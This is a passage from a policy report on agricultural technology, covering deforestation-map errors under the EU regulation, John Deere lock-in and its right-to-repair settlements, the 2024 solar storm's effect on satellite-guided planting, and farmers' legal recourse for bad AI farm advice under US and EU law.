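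There is some evidence that small growers have been excluded for a reason that better forest maps would not have fixed. In December 2023, when importers still expected the law to start a year later, Reuters reported that European companies had begun buying less coffee from small growers in Ethiopia and elsewhere. The companies were worried about the cost and difficulty of tracing coffee to individual plots.

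The first firm evidence on map errors could come in 2027 if importers record why they drop suppliers. Otherwise it will be hard to tell whether a supplier was dropped because of a false alarm, missing coordinates or an ordinary price change.

### The case for the regulation

The regulation's supporters are right that farming often replaces forest. Jiang and colleagues found that about 23 percent of mapped tree crops in South America, and 48 percent in Peru, stood on land that had lost forest cover since 2000. Some of that loss came from replanting, but some came from large new oil palm plantations. The World Resources Institute's *STATEMENT* (2026) welcomed the Commission's decision to keep the core legal text and called its plan practical and sensible.

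Plot coordinates can also protect growers. An importer who knows only that coffee came from a district with a lot of deforestation may avoid the whole district. With coordinates, the importer can accept coffee from one farm and reject coffee from the farm next to it. This helps honest growers only if their farms are correctly identified in the check.

If the JRC removed more tree-covered land from the map to protect coffee farms, it would probably remove some real forest as well. Version 2 already missed 8 percent of real forest, and someone who cleared that land after 2020 might pass a check based on the map.

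### Several maps, registers and field visits

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization offers a free tool called Whisp that compares a plot with many maps at once. For tree crops, it works through roughly these steps:

1. If the maps show no tree cover in 2020, the plot is low risk.
2. If a crop map shows coffee, cocoa or another tree crop there by 2020, the plot is low risk.
3. If the trees were disturbed before the cut-off, the plot is low risk, because someone was probably farming it already.
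4. If the only disturbance came after the cut-off, the plot is high risk.
5. If none of these applies, the user needs more information.

A shaded farm that no crop map includes may reach the last step. It doesn't fail, but someone still has to investigate.

Combining maps works best when their errors differ. Suppose three maps each label 20 percent of old farms as forest, and an importer suspects a farm only when all three label it as forest. The importer will wrongly suspect 0.8 percent of old farms (0.2³) if the errors are independent, but 20 percent if all three maps mislabel the same shaded farms. For shaded coffee, the figure is probably closer to 20 percent, because many maps use the same satellites and some reuse one another's data. Requiring all three maps to agree also means missing more deforestation. If each map independently labels 90 percent of real forest correctly, all three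 will correctly label only 73 percent of it.

The World Cocoa Foundation's *WCF publishes first ever assessment revealing accuracy of key maps cocoa companies* recommends combining several of the most accurate maps and requesting an independent test of any commercial map before using it. *Avoiding access inequity due to classification errors* proposes adding regional data on each crop to a global map and compensating smallholders and cooperatives who help collect the data. The Alliance has started a collection of this kind, Sample Earth, with about 100,000 dated points in Ghana and Vietnam. It plans to add Colombia and Honduras, but until it does, the collection will do little to help the Latin American coffee growers whose farms the Alliance considers most at risk.

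National registers could settle many cases without a satellite. Colombia's coffee federation has kept records of coffee farms for decades, and an entry from before 2021 is direct evidence that a plot was already a farm. A register started now can't provide this evidence unless someone inspects the plot. Old coffee trees would clear the grower, but young ones prove little, because the grower may have just replanted an old farm. Meine van Noordwijk of World Agroforestry, a research organisation, and colleagues recommend using field visits and official land records alongside maps.

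### Growers who are hard to register

Any register has to reach many growers. AidData's *Compliance in every cup?* puts the number of coffee farms at 12.5 million, 85 percent of them smallholdings. Recording a plot usually takes a smartphone or another GPS device, so growers without access to other digital farm services, such as the advice apps and forecasts described in earlier sections, are also the hardest to register.

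*The global divide in data-driven farming* (Mehrabi and colleagues, 2021) found that 3G or 4G networks served 24 to 37 percent of farms under one hectare, compared with 74 to 80 percent of farms over 200 hectares. Coverage has grown since then. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, estimated in 2025 that about 4 percent of the world's people lived outside mobile broadband coverage. That estimate can't replace the comparison by farm size, because it counts people and the remaining gaps are mostly rural. But lack of coverage is now a smaller obstacle than the price of a phone and data or not knowing how to use them. It also matters less for mapping, because a phone can record GPS coordinates offline and send them later from town.

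According to the GSMA's 2025 figures, women in low- and middle-income countries were 14 percent less likely than men to use mobile internet, and about 30 percent less likely in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. If a household's only smartphone belongs to the husband, a register may list him as the grower of coffee that his wife tends and sells. Language is another barrier. Many coffee growers in the Mexican state of Chiapas speak Tzotzil or Tzeltal, so they may not understand from a Spanish-language app why an alarm appeared or what evidence would clear it.

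Many growers will depend on a cooperative or exporter to map their land, which spares them the cost of a phone and a surveyor. But if the exporter keeps the coordinates and the proof that the farm is old, the grower can't easily take them to a competitor who offers a better price.

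## John Deere and dependence on a single vendor

Large American farms face vendor lock-in with their machinery. They depend on one supplier because they would lose data, compatibility or working equipment by leaving. A coffee grower whose exporter keeps the plot coordinates has the same problem on a smaller scale. Lock-in makes a bad recommendation harder to notice and more expensive to escape, though it seldom causes one. In 2026 John Deere agreed to settle two lawsuits over who may repair its equipment. The settlements widen access to its repair software but don't help farmers move field records to a competitor.

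### How one purchase leads to the next

A farmer might start with a Deere tractor that steers itself by satellite. Raw satellite positions are too imprecise for planting, so the tractor needs a correction signal, and Deere sells its own, called StarFire. The planter records where each seed went, and at harvest the combine records how much each part of the field yielded. Both sets of records go to Operations Center, Deere's online data store. Software then uses them to make next year's seed or fertilizer map and sends it back to the tractor.

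Each purchase is sensible because the new part works with what the farmer already owns. After ten years, though, switching to another brand of tractor may also mean replacing the display, the signal subscription and the software, and finding a way to move the records.

Data formats are a smaller obstacle than they used to be. PTx Trimble's *Farm Data Compatibility* shows that the company's platform can import six of seven types of data from Deere files, including field boundaries and the lines a tractor steers along. But it can import only one type from Ag Leader or Precision Planting, two other equipment brands. Some advisory software also connects directly to Deere's Operations Center. YaraPlus, from the Norwegian fertilizer company Yara, can import fields from it and send nitrogen maps back. These connections make it easier to change advisory software, but they give the farmer another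 reason to stay with Operations Center.

The vendor may also control who can see the records. Farmers who use Granular Insights, a farm data product from the seed and pesticide company Corteva, now have to ask Corteva to add or remove people from their operation's account.

### The lawsuits over repair software

A modern tractor contains electronic control units, small computers that run the engine and other parts. A farmer may be able to bolt on a new part in ten minutes, but some parts won't work until software has paired them with the machine. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, and five states sued Deere over that software.

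*FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes the FTC's complaint that Deere gave the full version of its repair program, Service ADVISOR, only to authorized dealers. Farmers and independent mechanics could get a weaker version that couldn't reprogram control units and lacked Deere's troubleshooting database. The FTC alleged that this raised repair prices and caused delays at planting and harvest. It also cited internal documents in which Deere treated the restrictions as a way to sell more parts.

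Deere called the suit baseless and denied that its way of distributing the tools harmed competition, according to *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* (Raza, 2026). It also argued that it couldn't monopolize repairs because its dealers do them. Judge Iain Johnston rejected that argument in June 2025 because Deere profits from the parts and decides who gets the tools. He was deciding whether the case could continue, so he didn't rule on whether the allegations were true.

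Johnston drew on a 1992 Supreme Court case involving Kodak to explain why farmers may not be able to fully account for repair costs when they choose a tractor. A buyer can know about the repair restrictions and still be unable to work out what they will cost over the life of the machine. The same is true of advisory software, and the cost of its errors is even harder to estimate in advance.

The FTC and Deere settled on 8 July 2026. For ten years, Deere must offer farmers and independent mechanics repair tools equivalent to those its dealers have. According to the FTC, these tools will let them reprogram electronic parts and restart a machine that has gone into "limp mode" after an emissions fault. Deere can charge for the tools, but the price must be fair and reasonable, judged partly by what dealers pay and what owners can afford. Deere doesn't have to share a new tool until more than half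 of its US dealer locations have access to it.

The states receive $1 million for their costs, and farmers receive no money from this case. The order gains the force of law when the judge signs it. The FTC's case page still listed the matter as pending after the announcement. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had opposed filing the suit and says it disrupted settlement talks that could have helped farmers sooner. Two planting seasons passed between the filing and the settlement.

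Money for farmers comes from a separate class action that began in 2022. Deere agreed in April 2026 to settle it for $99 million, with no finding of wrongdoing (Neeley, 2026, *Deere Settles Repair Lawsuit for $99M*). An expert hired by the farmers' side had estimated that farmers overpaid for repairs by $190 million to $387.3 million, but no court tested that estimate.

The class has more than 200,000 members, so the estimated overcharge averages at most about $950 to $1,940 per member. The fund averages less than $500 per member before lawyers' fees. Farmers who claim may get more than that if many others don't. Payments will be proportional to what each farmer spent on repair labour, according to the University of Maryland. Neither figure includes crops that farmers lost while waiting for a repair.

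Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer, has said that broken-down machinery cost him hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Farm Policy News' *Deere Must Face FTC Right to Repair Lawsuit, Judge Rules* (2025). He was a lead plaintiff in the class action but now objects to the settlement, partly because he considers the compensation inadequate. Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026) reports that he also hinted at misconduct by the class's lawyers, but the court said he had given no evidence of it. The deadline for objections was 4 December 2026. Farmers can file claims until 31 December, and the judge will hold a fairness hearing on 19 January 2027.

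### Deere's case for integration

Deere has long said that owners may repair their machines but shouldn't alter the built-in software, citing safety, emissions and engine performance. These concerns have some merit. A tractor can weigh more than ten tonnes, and someone who raises its engine power may exceed what its brakes and transmission can take. A later buyer may never learn that the tractor was modified. US law also prohibits disabling a vehicle's emissions controls.

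These are good reasons to stop people from rewriting the software, but not to keep a dealer's tools from a farmer who wants to install an approved part. The settlements roughly follow that distinction. RFD-TV's *Deere Settlement Gives Farmers Repair Claim Deadline Window* reports that the class settlement limits changes to core software and factory performance settings. The distinction is harder to apply to emissions systems, because a fault can make a tractor cut its own power in the middle of planting, but a farmer who can override the shutdown may be tempted to put off the repair.

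Integration also gives the farmer one company to call. When the tractor and guidance system come from different companies, each can blame the other's product for a problem. The companies can also stop working together. PTx Trimble provided steering technology for the machinery maker CNH for nearly two decades, but a separate dealer network now sells and supports PTx Trimble's products. Farmers who bought that steering technology through a CNH dealer may have to go elsewhere for help with it.

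The order's definition of repair resources includes Operations Center PRO Service, according to Western Ag Network's *Farmers Gain New Repair Rights in Deere Settlement* (2026). A farmer who avoids the dealer may therefore still depend on Deere for a subscription or licence to fix the tractor.

### The solar storm of May 2024

On 10 May 2024, a solar storm disturbed the upper atmosphere and distorted satellite signals across the Corn Belt during planting. Position errors reached 30 feet (about 10 metres), according to Live Science's *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers*. Corn rows are typically 30 inches apart.

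Deere's paid signal may have been an advantage during the Gannon storm. In *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA*, Griffin, Knipp and colleagues (2025) collected reports that free correction signals and single radio towers were disrupted more than paid satellite corrections, which include StarFire. But every brand depends on the same few satellite systems, so buying from several vendors would have given limited protection. A way to plant without satellites would have been more useful. Griffin and colleagues explain that planters once relied on mechanical row markers, which scratch a guide line in the soil, but satellite guidance let farmers stop using them and switch to wider planters. Michelle O'Connor, a Minnesota corn grower, said her Deere had no manual setting for planting, according to MPR News' *Gannon solar storm cost corn growers a billion dollars*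 (2026).

Other farmers could steer by hand but had lost automatic section control, which shuts off individual planter rows over ground already seeded. Some may have preferred to wait rather than waste seed.

Nobody measured the total loss. Griffin and colleagues calculated it for a typical farm in each state and multiplied by the number of farms they assumed the storm had affected:

loss per farm = acres planted per hour × hours lost × bushels lost per acre × price

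For an Illinois farm with a 16-row planter, they assumed 21.2 acres an hour, four lost hours and $4 a bushel. Corn planted three weeks after the storm would yield 48.7 bushels an acre less than corn planted that week:

21.2 × 4 × 48.7 × $4 ≈ $16,500

A four-hour outage can delay the afternoon's 85 acres by the equivalent of three weeks because the farm then plants every later field four hours late. For the harvest, this is much like planting those 85 acres last, so the loss depends on how late the farm finishes. If it finishes one week after the storm instead of three, the loss is only about $2,750. A farmer who makes up the four hours that same week loses nothing.

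The table gives the totals for 12 Midwestern states in millions of dollars. The first column is the assumed share of farms with satellite guidance that the storm affected.

| Farms affected | Planter | Planted 1 week late | Planted 2 weeks late | Planted 3 weeks late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12-row | 70 | 247 | 424 |
| 25% | 16-row | 94 | 329 | 565 |
| 75% | 12-row | 212 | 742 | 1,272 |
| 75% | 16-row | 282 | 988 | 1,695 |

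News reports have mostly cited a single figure from this range. Klaudt (2025), in *Could last year's Gannon space storm and GNSS outage impact farmers again?*, gives $565 million. MPR News gives more than $1 billion, with an average loss of $17,000 per affected farm, which is close to the model's worst case for Illinois.

The higher totals are hard to believe. If the outage affected 75 percent of farms and they used 16-row planters, Illinois farmers would have failed to plant 1.5 million acres in four hours. But the state planted only about 1.1 million acres that whole week, going from 32 to 42 percent complete. The outage lowered that figure, but four hours on a Friday shouldn't account for more planting than the rest of the week. Even the $565 million scenario implies that Illinois farmers missed planting about 510,000 acres. The method assumes every affected farm was about to plant corn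 with a large planter that afternoon, but some would have had wet fields or other work to do.

The yield penalty may also be too high. Griffin and colleagues also cite another set of Illinois figures, which implies a 10 percent penalty for a three-week delay rather than 24 percent. This would reduce the $16,500 loss to about $6,900. The true total was probably towards the bottom of the range, unless signals stayed bad for much longer than four hours on many farms.

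Farmers almost certainly bore most of the cost. On a farm with 1,000 acres of corn, even the $16,500 loss is about 2 percent of the harvest, and US crop insurance usually leaves at least the first 15 percent to the farmer. Space weather forecasters had warned airlines and power companies about the storm but didn't know it would matter to farmers. Many farmers thought their equipment had broken until they talked to friends. Griffin and colleagues suggest a live regional alert, which couldn't restore the signal but would save farmers from searching for faults in working equipment.

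By the same arithmetic, if the Illinois farm loses a ten-hour planting day waiting for a dealer's technician, it loses $6,900 to $41,300, depending on how late it finishes planting. That is two and a half times its loss in the storm. A breakdown affects only one farm at a time, so it is unlikely to make the news.

### Staying with a bad recommendation

Lock-in makes bad advice harder to detect. A farmer who doubts a nitrogen tool could test a rival's rate on a few strips, but the rival's software may need several years of yield records to suggest a rate, and the farmer's machine must be able to read its map. If either requirement isn't met, the farmer has only the neighbours' yields for comparison.

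Even a farmer who knows that the advice is poor may have reason to keep it. Suppose that changing suppliers would cost a 500-hectare farm $30,000 in equipment, data transfer and training, and that the new system would last five years. (These figures are invented.) The change pays only if the new advice is better by more than:

$30,000 ÷ (500 hectares × 5 years) = $12 per hectare per year

A nitrogen rate that is wrong by 22 kilograms a hectare costs about $12 on the example corn curve used for the nitrogen tools. This farmer would therefore put up with that error every year. If the rate is too high, the farm also applies 11 tonnes of surplus nitrogen a year, and people downstream may pay to remove some of it from their water.

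Software terms usually cap what a vendor owes for a lost crop, so the main penalty for bad advice is losing customers. That penalty is weaker when customers can't easily switch to another vendor.

### When Yara closed Atfarm

Farmers can also lose their records when a vendor discontinues a product. According to the FAO, Yara's satellite tool Atfarm mapped how well crops were growing and produced maps that machinery used to set the nitrogen rate for each part of a field. Yara closed Atfarm on 12 January 2026 and moved its functions to YaraPlus.

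Users who had exported their fields before the closure can upload the file to YaraPlus. According to YaraPlus, those who hadn't can ask the company to transfer their field boundaries, as long as they use the same email address. The instructions don't cover old nitrogen maps or records of past applications, or explain what happened to them.

A farmer can redraw a field boundary in a few minutes but can't reconstruct what the software recommended in 2023 without a saved copy. That makes it difficult to judge whether the advice was good, and harder still to prove in a dispute that it caused a loss. One season's records wouldn't be enough, because the best nitrogen rate varied so much from year to year in the Iowa trials.

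Yara offered more lenient transfer terms than some other companies. When ApRecs, a US farm records program, was about to close, its users could move to Agworld, sold by the same company, or export their history before 30 January 2025. Telus is steering users of Gatekeeper, Britain's leading farm management program, towards a new product. It hasn't set an end date for Gatekeeper and promises plenty of notice, according to Farmers Weekly's *How the market-leading farm management system is changing*.

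A tractor maker's closure can also leave owners without repairs. Monarch Tractor, which built electric self-driving tractors, released a statement resembling a farewell after reports that it was shutting down. Precision Farming Dealer's *Monarch Tractor Releases Statement Following Reports of Shutting Down* quotes the company as saying that scaling up had brought "unforeseen challenges". In July 2026, someone on the repair site iFixit asked for any service documents that would help keep Monarch's tractors working. A court can order Deere to share its repair tools, but a company that has closed may soon have nobody left to carry out such an order.

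### What the EU Data Act gives farmers

Farmers in the European Union have had stronger rights to their machines' data since 12 September 2025, when the EU Data Act (Regulation 2023/2854) began to apply. Anyone who owns, rents or leases a connected product, such as a tractor, can get, free of charge, the data it generates in a common machine-readable format. They can also tell the company that holds the data to send it to someone else. A French farmer could have a combine's yield readings sent to a rival company's nitrogen tool, continuously if that is technically feasible. The company holding the data may charge the rival a reasonable fee but can't charge the farmer.

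Manufacturers must also design connected products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 so that users can access the data easily and, where feasible, directly. Older machines are exempt, and farmers often keep tractors for decades.

The right covers raw readings and data that the company has cleaned up enough to be usable, but not results that the company's own software derives from them. A farmer can therefore get the yield readings but may have no right to the fertilizer recommendation based on them, so anyone who might want to challenge the advice should save a copy when it arrives. The Act covers data that the company can readily obtain and doesn't require it to keep a field's history forever. Companies can also insist on measures to protect trade secrets and, in exceptional cases, refuse to share the data.

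The access right would have done little for Atfarm's users, because the images came from satellites and not from their own machines. The Act's separate rules on cloud services might be more useful. Providers must let customers who switch take their data with them and give them at least 30 days after the changeover to retrieve it. Switching fees are banned from 12 January 2027. But these rules are written for customers who decide to leave, and it is less clear how much they help when the provider closes the service.

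Better access to data also doesn't guarantee that a competitor can use it. A nitrogen tool that receives ten years of yield readings still needs records of which seed the farmer planted and whether anyone calibrated the combine's yield sensor. And the Act doesn't help a farmer in Iowa, who has to rely on whatever export options the vendor provides.

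## What a farmer can recover under contract, US law and the EU's new liability rules

A farmer whose crop dies because of a software recommendation will probably recover little. Farm platforms often cap what they owe at $100 or a year's fees, US crop insurance doesn't cover the loss, and the EU's new product liability rules don't cover damage to property used only for work. Ordinary contract and negligence law can offer more, particularly in Germany, where courts restrict what a vendor can disclaim.

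Suppose a soybean grower pays $800 a year for an advisory model. It recommends a corn herbicide whose label doesn't list soybeans, and the spray kills 100 acres (about 40 hectares). The crop would have sold for $50,000. The farmer saves $10,000 in harvesting and other costs, so the loss is $40,000. Some of the spray also drifts next door and ruins $15,000 of a neighbour's vegetables. (These figures are invented.)

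### What four platforms promise

John Deere's *Your Farm. Your Data. Your Call* promotes the company's JD assistant as a way to turn farm data into "actionable recommendations". In its account terms, however, John Deere (2024) makes no promises about the accuracy or reliability of its sites, excludes lost profits even where the company was negligent, and limits its total liability to $100. The limit doesn't apply to gross negligence, deliberate harm or anything else the law doesn't let Deere exclude. Some Deere applications also have their own terms.

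BASF's xarvio Field Manager is closer to the example because it recommends crop protection products and when to apply them. Under BASF's *Field Manager Terms of Use* for the United States and Canada, the company owes a user at most $100 or the fees that user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. But the farm retailer pays for the licence, so a farmer who gets the app through a retailer may have paid BASF nothing, in which case the limit is $100.

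BASF also makes the farmer solely responsible for using any product or mixture the app recommends, and requires the farmer to follow the label. It accepts no liability for losses from ignoring the app's recommendations either, so the farmer bears the loss whether or not they follow them.

Bayer's Climate FieldView has similar terms in Australia. Its *Terms of Service* (2022) caps liability at a year's fees and tells farmers not to rely on the service alone. It also acknowledges that Australian consumer law entitles customers to compensation for reasonably foreseeable losses when a service fails. That law covers many business purchases, so an Australian farmer may be able to recover more than the cap.

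Plantix, a free app that diagnoses crop diseases from photographs, states that its information isn't professional advice and asks users to give up all claims as far as the law allows, rather than capping claims at a set sum (Plantix, 2023).

| Service | Promise about accuracy | Most the company agrees to pay |
|---|---|---|
| John Deere account | None | $100 |
| xarvio, US and Canada | None; BASF hasn't independently verified the app | $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater |
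| Climate FieldView, Australia | None; users should check all information | A year's fees, subject to consumer law |
| Plantix | None | No figure; users waive their claims |

With an $800 subscription, these caps would limit the soybean grower's recovery to between $100 and $800, or 0.25 to 2 percent of the loss. Small vendors use such caps too. Farmer First Agronomy, an Ohio company whose platform helps with spray records and tank mixes, also caps its liability at a year's fees in its *Platform Use Agreement and Limitation of Liability*.

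### Suing the vendor in the United States

Precision Farming Dealer discusses a similar hypothetical case, in which a platform wrongly advises a farmer it is safe to spray dicamba, a herbicide that drifts easily. The article cites no court ruling. Older disputes over seed, livestock and machinery are the best available guide to how a court might treat AI advice.

The farmer could start with the contract. US sales law gives buyers of goods an implied warranty that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. Software that runs online may count as a service, so the warranty might not apply. A vendor can also disclaim the warranty in conspicuous language, which is probably why BASF prints its disclaimer in capitals.

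A specific promise is harder to disclaim. If the app had displayed "safe on soybeans" beside the herbicide, the farmer could argue that this was a statement of fact and therefore an express warranty. A phrase such as "actionable recommendations" is too vague to support that argument.

Even if the vendor broke a promise, the farmer would still have to persuade a court not to enforce the cap. Courts usually enforce caps between businesses, but they can refuse if the terms are unconscionable, meaning extremely one-sided and imposed on a party with little real choice. A California appeals court refused in *A&M Produce v. FMC* (1982), where a farming company had bought a machine that couldn't sort tomatoes as fast as the harvest came in, and the seller relied on a printed form to avoid paying for the lost crop. The soybean grower could reasonably make the same argument about a $100 remedy for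 a $40,000 loss, but sales law is more lenient towards limits on commercial losses than limits on compensation for injuries. BASF also gives users only one year to claim, whereas sales law normally allows four.

The farmer's other main claim is negligence. According to Precision Farming Dealer, an adviser has to take the care a reasonable person in the same role would. A jury would decide whether other crop advisers would have recommended this herbicide for soybeans. None who had read the label would have, so carelessness should be fairly easy to prove. It would be much harder to prove with a nitrogen rate, since competent advisers often disagree by 30 kilograms a hectare.

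The claim could still fail under the economic loss rule, which generally bars a buyer from suing for negligence over a purely financial loss and leaves only a claim under the contract. The rule normally makes an exception for physical damage to property other than the product, and 100 acres of dead soybeans look like such damage. But some state courts have applied the rule to farm losses anyway, reasoning that a commercial buyer could have foreseen the damage and bargained over it. Michigan's supreme court did this in *Neibarger v. Universal Cooperatives* (1992), where dairy farmers blamed a milking system for harming their cows. Wisconsin's did the same in a 2005 case about calves that died after drinking a milk substitute.

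Idaho's supreme court took a different approach in *Duffin v. Idaho Crop Improvement Association* (1995). A farmer planted certified seed potatoes that turned out to be diseased. The court recognised a special relationship between the farmer and the association that certified the seed, because the association had promoted its certificate to persuade growers to rely on it. A software vendor that advertises its agronomic expertise does something similar but, unlike the association, isn't the only body that can offer its service.

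Deere's and BASF's liability caps cover negligence as well as contract claims, so they still apply if a farmer gets past the economic loss rule. To recover more than the cap, the farmer would probably need to prove gross negligence. Deere's terms exempt gross negligence from the cap, and many states don't let a company disclaim liability for it. One wrong recommendation wouldn't normally be enough, but the claim would be much stronger if the vendor already had complaints about the same herbicide on soybeans and left the recommendation in place.

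In most states, a court also reduces a farmer's compensation by the farmer's own share of the fault. If it assigned 40 percent of the fault to a farmer who hadn't read the label, the $40,000 would become $24,000. North Carolina, whose law governs BASF's US terms, is one of the few states where any fault by the claimant can defeat a negligence claim.

The farmer is unlikely to recover money from the herbicide's manufacturer, because it never claimed that the product was safe on soybeans. The farmer would have a stronger case if the label had made that claim. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), a herbicide damaged the crops of Texas peanut farmers with alkaline soil, although its label recommended it wherever peanuts are grown. The US Supreme Court held that federal pesticide law didn't block state-law claims such as breach of an express warranty.

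### The neighbour and the pesticide label

Federal pesticide law prohibits spraying a crop that the pesticide's label doesn't list, whoever recommended it. On a listed crop, a farmer may generally use less than the stated dose or target a weed that the label doesn't mention. Federal law provides for a warning before a farmer's first fine, and state penalties vary.

The violation also strengthens the neighbour's claim against the farmer. A court can treat it as evidence of carelessness, and some courts treat breaking a safety law as carelessness in itself. In some states, a neighbour doesn't have to prove carelessness if the spray came from the air. Washington's supreme court imposed strict liability in *Langan v. Valicopters* (1977), after pesticide from a crop-dusting helicopter reached an organic farm. Vegetables that survive the spray may still be worthless, because growers can't legally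 sell food carrying residues of a pesticide with no approved limit for that crop.

The neighbour could also sue the vendor, and the cap wouldn't apply because the neighbour never accepted the app's terms. But BASF's terms require users to reimburse the company for claims and legal costs that arise from their use of the app. If the neighbour won $15,000 from BASF, the company could try to recover the money from the farmer. If it succeeded, the farmer's total loss would be at least $55,000. It might not succeed, because courts tend to read such clauses narrowly when a company wants someone else to pay for its own negligence.

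A farm liability policy doesn't cover the farmer's own soybeans. It may cover the neighbour's vegetables, but many policies exclude chemical drift unless the farmer has paid for extra cover.

Hiring a licensed applicator would have given the farmer a second check and another party to sue. Commercial applicators must follow the label too, and a competent one would have noticed before filling the tank that it didn't list soybeans. Many states also require commercial applicators to carry insurance or post a bond.

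### Why US crop insurance doesn't cover bad advice

Federal crop insurance covers only losses from unavoidable, naturally occurring events. The standard policy excludes damage from anyone's actions, including chemical drift, and damage from failing to follow good farming practices. The soybean grower's loss falls under both exclusions. The insurer would treat the dead acres as if they had produced the full insured yield, so it would pay nothing for them. The neighbour's policy wouldn't cover the drift damage either.

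The good-practice test matters more when bad weather and bad advice reduce the same harvest. Suppose a policy guarantees 40 bushels an acre, and the farmer harvests 20 after a drought. The insurer decides that the farmer lost 10 of the other 20 by applying too little fertilizer on an app's advice. It adds those 10 to the harvest and pays for a shortfall of 10 bushels instead of 20. At $10 a bushel, the insurer pays the farmer $10,000 less on 100 acres.

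Good farming practices are production methods that agricultural experts in the area generally recognise and that allow the crop to produce at least the yield on which the guarantee is based. The policy defines agricultural experts as people who work for the extension service or a university's agriculture department, or others approved by the federal insurer. Their research or occupation must relate to the crop or practice in question.

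An app isn't a person, so its recommendation alone can't meet the test. This makes little difference if the app recommends what the state university recommends. But if it recommends a better method than local experts use, farmers who follow it risk losing insurance money until those experts accept the method. The rule therefore discourages farmers from acting on a model's most original advice, but it also keeps the public, which subsidises the premiums, from insuring every untested method that a vendor promotes.

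Farmers can reduce this risk by asking the insurer beforehand whether it will accept a practice, or by getting a local extension specialist to endorse the recommendation in writing. They can also ask the government to review an unfavourable decision. After that, a court can overturn the decision only if it was arbitrary or capricious, so evidence that the app was right may not be enough.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

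The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that companies place on the EU market after 9 December 2026. It imposes strict liability on software makers, including providers of AI systems, whether the software runs on a phone or in the cloud. Products already on the market remain under the previous rules, from 1985, but an existing app can come under the new rules if an update or the AI's continued learning substantially modifies it.

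For the people it covers, the directive removes most of the obstacles a US farmer would face. Claimants have to show only that the product was defective and caused the damage. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect, and a warning alone doesn't make a defective product safe. The vendor has to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant makes a plausible case. If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. No contract can limit the vendor's liability, so a $100 cap would be void.

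None of this helps the soybean grower, because Article 6 of the final text excludes damage to "property used exclusively for professional purposes", and a crop grown for sale fits that description. Only natural persons have a right to compensation, so a farm that operates as a company couldn't claim even without this exclusion. Purely financial losses aren't covered either.

The results can look odd when one faulty recommendation harms several people:

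| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Soybeans grown only for sale | No |
| Maize that a family partly eats and partly sells | Probably |
| A neighbour's commercial vegetables | No |
| A neighbour's private garden | Yes |
| Injury to the person driving the sprayer | Yes |
| Field records used for the business | No |

The neighbour might recover the value of some roses while the farmer recovers nothing for 100 acres. The family's maize probably qualifies because the directive covers property with both private and professional uses. This could help smallholders in countries such as Romania, where many households eat part of what they grow. The directive is somewhat more generous than the 1985 rules, which covered only property that people used mainly for private purposes.

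The directive's stated reason for the exclusion is that its purpose is to protect natural persons. Another argument is that businesses can negotiate their contracts and insure themselves. This is reasonable for a supermarket chain buying software, but much less convincing for a farmer who can't negotiate the vendor's terms and whose crop insurance may exclude the loss.

### Is a recommendation software or information?

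The directive treats software as a product but does not treat information as one, so it doesn't apply to the content of an e-book or a media file. A spray recommendation has features of both software and information, so a claim could fail even if the claimant has the right kind of loss.

In *VI v. Krone-Verlag* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered whether information alone can make a product defective. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper defective, because the advice was a service and not part of the physical paper.

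A US appeals court reached a similar result in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a case brought by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. It ruled that the ideas in the book weren't a product. But it distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. The judges suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might also count as a product.

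This distinction would work reasonably well for farm software. If an app only displays a published table of herbicide doses and the table is wrong, the error looks like information. If a model calculates a recommendation from the farmer's crop, weeds and weather, the error comes from running the software, and the directive's makers had damage from running software in mind. Deere's See & Spray is easier to classify because its software controls the nozzles of a physical machine.

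A general chatbot is the hardest case because its answer reads like a magazine column but is also the output of a program. I expect courts to treat a defect in how the model produces answers as a software defect, since otherwise almost every failure of an AI adviser would fall outside the directive. But a vendor could plausibly cite the horseradish case, and the question will stay open until courts rule on it.

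### What national law in Europe still offers

The directive doesn't affect existing contract and negligence claims, so the soybean grower can still bring them under national law. German law is particularly helpful because courts there review standard terms even in contracts between businesses. A company can't use such terms to escape liability for negligently breaching its most important contractual obligations.

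BASF's *FIELD MANAGER APP* contains older terms for British users, governed by German law. If BASF negligently breaches an essential contractual obligation, it must compensate the user for the foreseeable damage typical of such a breach. A dead crop is a foreseeable result of recommending the wrong herbicide, so the farmer could claim the full $40,000 instead of the $800 that the cap in BASF's North American terms for the same app would allow.

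BASF would still have a defence, because it also excludes liability for the app's content. The outcome would depend on whether giving a sound recommendation is an essential obligation. A farmer who pays for spraying advice could reasonably argue that it is, because that advice is what the contract is for. However, the terms require disputes to go to three arbitrators in Frankfurt, and the arbitrators' and lawyers' fees could use up much of the $40,000.

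German negligence law also protects commercial property. In 1968 the Federal Court of Justice ruled on a claim by a poultry farmer who had lost thousands of hens to fowl pest after a vet injected them with contaminated vaccine. The court made the manufacturer prove that it hadn't been careless, because the farmer had no way to know what had happened in the factory. Farmers are just as poorly placed to find out how a vendor trained and tested its model. If courts applied this reasoning to AI advice, farmers would have much less to prove.

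France has gone further by applying strict product liability to damage to professional as well as private property. The Court of Justice accepted this under the old directive in *Moteurs Leroy Somer* (2009), reasoning that damage to professional property was outside the directive's scope. The new directive is worded differently, and the Court may need to rule again on whether France can keep its broader rule.

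The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims over AI easier. It would have applied to any losses that national law covers, including those of companies. In some cases, once a claimant had proved that a vendor was careless, the court would have presumed that the carelessness caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

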